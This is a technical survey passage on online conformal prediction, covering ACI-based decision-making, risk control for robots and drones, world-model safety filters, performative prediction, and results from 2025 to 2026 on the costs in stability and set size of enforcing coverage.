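The table gives the average loss when protection incurred a loss one tenth as large as the harm it prevented. "Raw probabilities" means acting on the model's output unchanged. "Corrected costs" means adjusting each action's predicted loss to correct for past errors, without prediction sets. ACI and DtACI (the weighted mixture of ACI copies) used a worst-case rule without learned corrections.

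| Decision | Raw probabilities | Corrected costs | ACI | DtACI | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
| Complaints | 0.244 | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| Air quality | 2.852 | 2.823 | 3.248 | 3.264 | 2.749 |
| Flooding | 0.834 | 0.823 | 2.849 | 3.665 | 0.769 |

All three conformal methods covered between 89.9% and 91.2% of outcomes, so coverage does not explain the differences. Acting on ACI's sets was worse than acting on the raw probabilities in three of the four problems. In the electricity data, prices were normal about 98% of the time, so always issuing the set "normal" would exceed the 90% coverage target. ACI got close to the target by leaving at least 6% of its sets empty, and its decision rule cuts electricity use when a set is empty. DCP also issued empty sets, but its rule then picks the action with the lowest expected loss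 under the corrected probabilities.

Much of DCP's advantage over the raw probabilities comes from correcting a biased model. The model gave price spikes an average probability of 4.2%, but they occurred only 1.8% of the time. For electricity and complaints, correcting the costs directly achieved more than 80% of DCP's improvement without using any sets. For air quality and flooding, the difference between the two methods was within the statistical uncertainty.

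Further tests suggest that the corrections matter more than the choice of level. Using a single fixed level changed DCP's loss by at most 3%, except on air quality, where it increased the loss. Adding the corrections to ACI's sets reduced ACI's loss in all twelve settings tested. When protection cost a quarter as much as the harm, instead of a tenth, acting on the raw probabilities did slightly better than DCP on air quality.

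### Controlling average loss instead of misses

Feedback can also control a loss directly. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replace the miss indicator in ACI's update with any bounded loss l_t. For a target average loss r, the update is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + γ(l_t − r),

where a larger θ gives a larger set. The proof requires that the set contain everything once θ exceeds some limit M, with a loss below r, and that it be empty once θ falls below some limit m, with a loss above r. The rest of the proof is the same as ACI's. For losses between 0 and 1 and a starting value between m and M, the average loss after T rounds differs from r by at most

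(M − m + γ)/(γT).

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* notes that its core theory does not require the feedback to be the slope of any loss, which allows similar generalizations.

In one test, a neural network estimated the distance to every pixel in road images, and the loss was the share of pixels whose interval missed the true distance. With a 20% target, the loss averaged 20.0% over 2,000 images, and the intervals averaged 18 metres wide. But the missed pixels could all belong to the car ahead, so Feldman and colleagues extend the method to several losses at once, such as an added one for the centre of the image.

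Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the sets and tune the decision itself. Their parameter λ makes a robot's planning more aggressive as it rises, and each round adds η(r − l_t) to it. A full prediction set is always safe, but a robot may have no safe action, or may need several rounds to brake. The proof therefore assumes a setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most r. After t ≥ K rounds, the average loss is then at most

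r + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The method was tested in a simulation where a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians from a video recording. A planner that avoided ACI's prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at all three step sizes, one of which was zero. ACI enlarged its sets even after wrong predictions about distant pedestrians. The sets sometimes left the robot no path, so it stopped and pedestrians walked into it. At three step sizes, the new controller crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, but it collided at a fourth, the smallest.

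The controller's target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest pedestrian. A planner that ignored pedestrians averaged 4.1 metres and still hit one, so meeting this target does not make a robot safe.

### Why the guarantee survives feedback from actions

When a robot brakes or turns, it changes what it observes next. ACI's coverage guarantee still holds, because it applies to every sequence of outcomes, including those the robot's actions helped produce.

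Regret bounds also remain true, but they become much less meaningful. Suppose other cars cut in whenever a self-driving car leaves a large gap. Ordinary regret would evaluate a larger gap on the recorded traffic, without the extra cars it would have attracted. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) defines policy regret, which compares a method with what would have happened under the alternative actions. It proves that if a method observes only the losses of its own actions, it cannot guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T against every opponent that reacts to its past actions. Such a guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent actions.

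Long-run coverage does little for safety if the misses cluster in dangerous moments, because later covered rounds can restore the average even after a collision. A vehicle that makes 20 predictions a second with a 10% miss rate can miss every prediction for six seconds of each minute, and those may be the six seconds it spends near an obstacle. Such clustering is plausible because unusual situations are often both dangerous and hard to predict.

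*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes ACI react more strongly to harmful misses. A miss that coincides with a safety violation of cost c, between 0 and 1, counts as 1 + βc instead of 1. The average of these weighted misses converges to α, so the average cost is at most α/β in the long run, provided the controller always has an action that satisfies its safety constraint.

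In a simulation of driving a car up a hill, this method violated the safety limit in 1.5% of steps, compared with 6.0% for ACI, when both had a 10% target. But the weighting also makes the method miss less often overall, so part of the improvement comes from greater caution. ACI with a 1% target violated the limit in 0.9% of steps, with a lower average cost and a better task score than the weighted method with a 10% target. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weighting is better than choosing a stricter target.

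Controlling risk in each round requires more knowledge. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to keep the expected loss below a limit in every round, and assumes a known fallback policy that already meets this limit.

### Robots that plan with a learned model

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change after an action, using a compressed representation called a latent state. A safety filter can use these predictions to replace a dangerous action, but it may act too late if they are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) measures the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera images. ACI turns these errors into a radius around the next prediction. The filter then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest estimated safety, and switches to a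 safe action if this estimate is too low.

In the first simulation of the new filter, a car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Earlier filters failed to prevent a collision. One relied on disagreement among several networks, but they all made similar wrong predictions. Another, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), applies ACI to the gap between a safety estimate and its training target. Both quantities came from the same wrong model, so the gap stayed at zero for several steps. The new filter's prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away.

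In a simulated task with a robot arm, the new filter had the fewest failures when the model had only its natural errors. When Cao and Bansal added timing errors and delayed images, the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures but often left the task unfinished. They also made 480 runs on a real arm that replayed recorded movements to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one. Because the movements were fixed, this test does not show how well the arm would have continued after an intervention.

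The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. The filter caps the radius, so ACI's proof no longer applies directly, and the cap needs its own calibration. With the settings used on the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that the prediction error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that limit is 56% of steps. Even this guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can break that exchangeability. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

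### Covering several steps ahead

A drone planning a path between obstacles needs an error bound for the whole path, not only the next step. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) simulates a quadcopter that plans half a second ahead and updates its plan 20 times a second. The quadcopter needs a bound on the disturbance from wind and model error but cannot measure acceleration directly, so the score is the largest gap between measured and predicted movement over any part of the last half second.

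Each score arrives only after its half second ends, so the method rotates through ten thresholds and updates each one every ten steps, much like the separate loops that El Halabi and Brandt analysed for delayed outcomes. It also assumes that the disturbance can change by at most L per second, so a disturbance that peaks at D needs at least D/L seconds to build up or die down. If that rise or fall fits within the half second, it adds at least D²/(2L) to the score. A threshold of q therefore limits the disturbance to √(2Lq). For example, with L = 4 and q = 0.08, the limit is 0.8 metres per second squared.

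In a five-second flight through a narrow gap, the limit held 98.8% of the time, against a target of 90%. A rival method's limit held only 50% of the time, and its quadcopter hit an obstacle. When Cherenson and Panagou stopped the model from learning during the flight, the limit held 94.0% of the time, but the safety margins became too wide for the quadcopter to pass through the gap.

The long-run guarantee is weak for such a short flight, because each threshold is updated at most ten times. With a step size of a tenth of the largest possible score, the bound on the coverage error after ten updates is 110%. The safety theorem also assumes that the controller can always find a safe action for the current margin, and it still allows 10% of half-second windows to be unsafe.

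### When predictions change the population

Predictions can also change the population they describe. A loan, for example, can help a borrower repay other debts or add to their burden. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage after a lender has retrained its model until the model and borrowers' behaviour stop changing each other. Their constant L bounds how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. In their lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score.

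If L is below 1, coverage at this equilibrium is possible but requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite sample can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such environment.

To see why, suppose that in one market the probability of default is always 1 percentage point above the forecast, up to 99%, and in another it is 1 point below, down to 1%. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to 99% in the first market and 1% in the second. But at any given forecast, the two markets differ by at most 2 points, so a small sample isn't enough to distinguish them. For larger samples, the same argument works with a smaller difference. A prediction set that must be reliable in both markets therefore has to include both default and repayment.

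This is consistent with ACI's guarantee, which concerns the average miss rate over all rounds and lets the sets keep changing. A lender using ACI would reach the target miss rate in either market, but could not choose an informative set from early data and guarantee its coverage after the market settles.

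## What enforcing coverage costs in stability and set size, 2025 to 2026

A method that keeps its miss rate on target for every sequence must produce prediction sets that are unstable or too large. With a constant step size, for example, ACI's instantaneous coverage keeps fluctuating even if conditions never change. Results from 2025 and 2026 show how much of the instability and extra size comes from the guarantee itself and therefore can't be removed by a better update rule.

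### Fewer misses or shorter sets

Srinivas considers outcomes between 0 and 1 and compares a method's sets with the best fixed interval, the shortest single interval that covers 90% of the outcomes in hindsight. If the data are exchangeable, a method can produce sets that are essentially no longer than this interval, with a miss rate that exceeds 10% by at most order √(log T/T). No method can do this on arbitrary sequences, because past outcomes don't determine whether a recent increase in scale will last.

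Suppose a sequence of 10,000 rounds starts with three phases of 1,000 rounds each. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 10^(−6) in the first phase, between 0 and 0.001 in the second, and between 0 and 1 in the third. After any of these phases, outcomes may fall below 10^(−9) for all remaining rounds. The best fixed interval may miss 10% of outcomes, so it can leave out the 1,000 from the phase that just ended, which makes it 1,000 times shorter than that phase's range.

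To cover half the outcomes in a phase, a method needs sets that average at least half the phase's range. If the outcomes then shrink, those sets will have been 500 times as long as the best fixed interval. A method that always avoids such long sets must cover less than half the outcomes in every phase, so it misses at least 1,500 outcomes instead of 1,000. ACI with γ = 0.005 misses at most 1,021, so it cannot always avoid the long sets.

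Nine phases, each with ten times the range of the one before, give a different trade-off over the same range of scales. A method then either issues sets at least 5 times as long as the best fixed interval or misses at least 4,500 outcomes. In general, if a method's longest set is never more than μ times as long as the best fixed interval, its misses on some sequence are at least of order

αT × log(1/w)/log μ,

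up to a maximum of order T. Here w is the smallest length that counts, so a best fixed interval shorter than w counts as w. If the limit applies only to the average length, log μ + log(1/α) replaces log μ.

For μ above 3, a simple algorithm achieves this trade-off. It keeps an interval until that interval would have missed more than αT of the outcomes so far. It then finds the shortest interval that would have missed at most αT of them and stretches it by a factor of μ around its centre. The best fixed interval misses at most αT outcomes, so the interval found before stretching is never longer than the best fixed one. After the first 2αT + 1 rounds, each replacement is at least (μ − 1)/2 times as long as the interval before it. The algorithm therefore makes few replacements, and each interval adds at most αT + 1 misses.

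This protection can also cause extra misses on independent data. After 2,000 of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm may still use an interval that would have missed half of the outcomes so far, in case that half turns out to be outliers. Srinivas proves that extra misses are unavoidable for any method that limits its longest set to μ times the length of the best fixed interval on every sequence. For some distribution, such a method must miss a number of independently drawn outcomes of order αT times the smaller of log(1/α) and log(1/w)/log μ.

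The best fixed interval can be a poor benchmark for users who need reliable intervals on difficult days. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 90% of days and between 0 and 100 on the remaining, difficult days. An interval from 0 to 1 covers 90.1% of all outcomes but misses 99% of those on difficult days. Covering 90% of outcomes on each kind of day requires intervals with an average length of 9.8.

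### Holding the miss count tighter than chance

Gui and colleagues measure how much enforcing coverage reduces stability, instead of how much it lengthens the prediction sets. Their constraint requires the miss rate to be within κT^(−β) of α on every sequence, after any number of rounds T. The number of misses can then differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β). With κ = 1, the largest allowed difference after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 misses for β = 1/4, 100 for β = 1/2, and 1 for β = 1. ACI with a constant step size satisfies the constraint with β = 1 and a larger κ. For a β below 1, ACI satisfies it with steps that shrink like t^(−(1−β)).

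The benchmark is an ideal method that knows the data distribution and has exactly 90% coverage in every round, given the past. Its misses are independent and have probability 0.1, so their number over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. A constraint that allows an imbalance of only 10 therefore often has to override correct sets, requiring sets that contain everything after too many misses and empty sets after too few.

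Gui and colleagues count the rounds in which the outcome falls inside one method's set but outside the other's. If both methods apply thresholds to the same score, the expected number of these rounds equals the expected gap between instantaneous coverage and 90%, summed over all rounds.

A tight constraint forces the constrained method to disagree with the ideal one. If the imbalance may never exceed 1, the constrained method's imbalance can change by at most 2 over a block of 400 rounds, while the ideal method's changes by 4.8 on average, up or down. The two methods must therefore disagree at least 2.8 times per block on average, or at least 70 times in 10,000 rounds and 7,000 times in a million. For other values of β above 1/2, the proof uses blocks with a length of order T^(2−2β), and the number of forced disagreements is of order T^β. If β is below 1/2, the permitted imbalance grows faster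 than √T. The ideal method's imbalance then rarely reaches the limit by chance, and the expected number of forced disagreements stays bounded as T grows.

A method that doesn't know the distribution also has to learn it, which causes disagreements of order √T even without any constraint. For split conformal prediction with α = 0.1, a normal approximation gives about 48 in 10,000 rounds and 480 in a million. Together, the two costs make the smallest achievable number of disagreements of order

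T^max(1/2, β).

Gui and colleagues call the change at β = 1/2 a phase transition. The long-run guarantee does not affect the rate until β exceeds 1/2, when it becomes the main limit on the rate.

### Overriding only when necessary

With steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)), ACI does worse than this optimum for every β strictly between 0 and 1. Its threshold keeps fluctuating by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size, which leads to disagreements of order T^((1+β)/2). This result assumes that the scores have a density bounded above and away from zero. Ignoring constants, the rates give the following numbers of disagreements in a million rounds:

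| β | ACI | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,900 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 125,900 | 15,800 |

Truncated split conformal prediction achieves the best possible rate. In every round t, it computes the usual split conformal set from all past scores and replaces that set in only two cases:

- if a miss would raise the surplus of misses above κt^(1−β), it issues the full set;
- if a covered outcome would raise the shortage above κt^(1−β), it issues the empty set.

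With β = κ = 1/2, the limit in round 10,000 is 50 misses, well above the typical chance imbalance of 30.

The optimality proof compares truncated split conformal prediction with a truncated version of the ideal method. Truncating two sequences of misses can at most double the number of rounds in which they differ, so the two truncated methods disagree at most twice as often as the untruncated ones. Adding the effect of truncating the ideal method completes the bound.

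In simulations of 250,000 rounds with independent data, truncation had almost no effect at β = 0.3. Under the same long-run guarantee, ACI accumulated disagreements faster than the truncated method at all three values of β in the table, even though it started at the correct threshold.

At β = 1, the forced disagreements grow in proportion to T, so some instability is permanent. But constant-step ACI has much more instability than its guarantee requires. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, the guarantee limits the imbalance to 21 misses, and ACI's instantaneous coverage is off by about 3.8 percentage points on average. By a random-walk approximation, truncating the ideal method at the same limit would change whether the set covers the outcome in only about 0.2% of rounds. But the interventions would be more extreme, with about 1.1% of sets containing every possible outcome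 and 0.1% empty.

The optimality result applies to independent data from one distribution, and the method can do badly after a shift. Suppose the town's evenly spread forecast errors double after 10,000 days. The old scores keep the threshold near 9 megawatts, so the usual intervals miss about 55% of the time. Once the surplus reaches its limit, about four in five sets must contain every possible value until enough new scores accumulate. ACI would have raised its threshold to the right value.

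### A budget that applies in every round

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a stricter limit on misses. After every round t, the number of misses so far must be at most αt, rounded down. For α = 0.1, no misses are allowed before round 10, so the first nine sets must contain every possible outcome. Liu's example is an inspector who predicts the possible faults of each part and needs one unit of a correction budget for each fault left off the list. The budget starts at zero and grows by one unit before parts 10, 20, 30 and so on. The inspector can't exceed it at any point, even if later parts would make up for the extra misses.

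This one-sided constraint allows no surplus of misses but any shortage, so a method that always issues the full set satisfies it. The constraint of Gui and colleagues allows a limited surplus and a limited shortage. They show that if the shortage is unlimited, the best rate remains √T even under a tight limit on the surplus, because a method can accumulate unused misses.

Liu measures the extra set size from enforcing coverage as the total size of a method's sets minus the total for the smallest sets with a 10% miss probability. This requires the full set to have a finite size. Even a method that knows the distribution needs the extra size, because the probability that an ideal method stays within the budget for T rounds is only of order 1/√T.

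In one of Liu's examples, the shortest interval with miss probability q has length 1 − 1.25q + 0.25q². At α = 0.1, each allowed miss that goes unused adds 1.2 units of length. A round with miss probability p instead of 0.1 adds a further (p − 0.1)²/4. For a method that always uses the shortest interval, the total expected extra length is the sum of these two amounts.

How fast the price grows depends on when someone evaluates it:

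- If the evaluation takes place at one final round T that the method knows in advance, the smallest possible expected price is of order log T.
- If the expected price has to stay low at every round up to T, its largest value is at least of order T^(1/3).
- If the evaluator picks the most expensive moment of each run in hindsight, the expected price at that moment is at least of order √T.

The log T rate is possible because the method can time its misses to use up its budget exactly at the end. Liu's Counting controller starts from all sequences of misses that stay within the budget and use all of it by round T. In each round, it sets the miss probability to the share of the remaining sequences that have a miss in that round. For T = 20, the first miss can come in any round from 10 to 19 and the second only in round 20, so there are ten sequences. After nine full sets, the miss probability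 is 1/10 in round 10, 1/9 in round 11 if round 10 had no miss, and so on. In round 20, the controller forces a miss by outputting an empty set.

A method that has to keep the expected extra set size low throughout cannot rely on using up its reserve of unused misses at the end. Holding a reserve of up to L misses adds an amount proportional to L to the total set size. Keeping the reserve between 0 and L requires changes in the miss probability of order 1/L, which add an amount of order 1/L² per round. Over T rounds, the total is of order L + T/L², which is smallest when L is of order T^(1/3). Liu's Barrier controller therefore lets its reserve vary between zero and about t^(1/3), favouring larger sets near the lower limit and smaller sets near the upper one.

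The √T rate comes from random variation in the number of misses. When chance produces too many, the method has to compensate with larger sets, so the total size varies too. In Liu's example, a typical deviation of 30 misses over 10,000 rounds corresponds to 36 units of length. These deviations in size cancel out in expectation at a fixed round, but not if the evaluator picks the worst round of each run.

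These rates hold only if the shortest length is a curved function of the miss probability. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shortest length at miss probability q is 1 − q, so varying q adds no length, and all three methods' extra lengths stay below 1. The extra length is also small in the curved example. Over 16,380 rounds, Barrier's largest expected extra length was 18.9 units, compared with about 5.7 for the best possible method. The ideal sets have a total length of about 14,400, so even Barrier adds only about 0.13%.

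Liu also tested the constraint on California house prices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. ACI exceeded the budget in every run, by up to 12 misses. A guard that issues the full set whenever another miss could break the budget removed all violations, but made the average interval 2.9% longer with a linear model and 4.1% longer with an ensemble of decision trees. Barrier's intervals were 1.3% and 1.8% shorter than guarded ACI's, respectively. The houses came in random order, so the experiment did not include drift. The guard would still enforce the budget under drift if outcomes arrived immediately, but sets could become much larger.

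### Coverage at each moment when drift is limited

None of these constraints limits the probability that the next set misses the outcome. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that without assumptions about the data, no method with bounded sets can keep this probability at or below α in every round, even with high probability. The distribution can always change just after the method issues its set, so that the outcome almost certainly falls outside it.

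Fang shows that a method can instead control the average of these miss probabilities. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the average over all rounds so far stays at or below α at every moment. ACI does not promise this, because it controls the misses that actually happened, and good luck can hide a higher probability. Fang's method adds a margin for luck and a fixed buffer to the miss count in ACI's rule. The next level is

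α + γ(αt − misses − margin − buffer).

For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the buffer must be at least 20.9. The level therefore starts slightly below zero, and the method outputs full sets until the allowance αt exceeds the margin. A similar method controls the average over a recent window. The resulting loss of efficiency disappears if the window grows fast enough, but not if its length is fixed.

Limits on drift make stronger guarantees possible. Liang and colleagues bound training-conditional regret, their name for the expected gap between instantaneous coverage and its target, summed over all rounds. If the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times, the best achievable total is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

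√((N + 1)T).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average gap over 10,000 rounds is 1 percentage point without changes and 3.2 points with nine changes.

For gradual drift, let V be the total movement of the score distribution, where the movement in one round is the largest change in the coverage of any fixed threshold. The best total is then of order

√T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With V = 1, the average gap is about 5.6 points over 10,000 rounds and 1.1 points over a million. If the drift continues at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the average gap never shrinks.

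The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in how many past scores to use. With m scores, the sampling error is of order 1/√m, and drift at a rate of v per round adds an error of about vm because older scores are out of date. The two errors balance at m = v^(−2/3), which is 464 scores if v is 1/10,000. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) finds the same order for the best window, T^(2/3), when the distribution moves at a bounded rate relative to the whole series. Its analysis allows weak dependence between successive observations.

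Liang and colleagues' algorithm, DriftOCP, does not need to know N or V. It works as follows:

1. Divide time into blocks of 3, 9, 27 and so on rounds, and set each block's threshold to the 90% point of the scores in the previous block.
2. After every outcome, examine each stretch of rounds in the current block that ends with this outcome. Divide the difference between its actual and expected number of covered rounds by the square root of its length.
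3. If the result exceeds a limit for any stretch, start again with a block of 3 rounds.

Checking every stretch matters because too much coverage early in a block can cancel out too little coverage later.

The limit used in the proof is very conservative. For the block that starts in round 1,093, the limit is about 69, and even an unbroken run of misses would take about 6,000 rounds to reach it. The block lasts only 2,187 rounds, so the test cannot detect anything during it. The theorem therefore describes how the total gap grows over very long periods, but gives little assurance about how quickly the algorithm reacts over shorter ones.

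The guarantee also requires independent observations, continuous score distributions and score functions trained on separate data. A second version lets the model keep learning from the stream. It requires that replacing one of m training examples change any prediction by at most a constant divided by m, and that the distribution of outcomes have no sharp spikes. Its bound depends on drift in the data, which can be much larger than drift in the scores.

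*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) also considers independent data, and scores each past case with a model trained only on earlier cases. The method's coverage is almost as good as it would be for exchangeable data if most past distributions are close to the present one. After a lasting shift, this is true only once most of the record comes from after the shift.

Methods that rely on limited drift may not keep long-run coverage on target if their assumptions fail. DriftOCP, for example, does not enforce a limit on misses that holds for every sequence. Gui and colleagues leave open how a method could combine such a limit with informative sets and good instantaneous coverage under drift.
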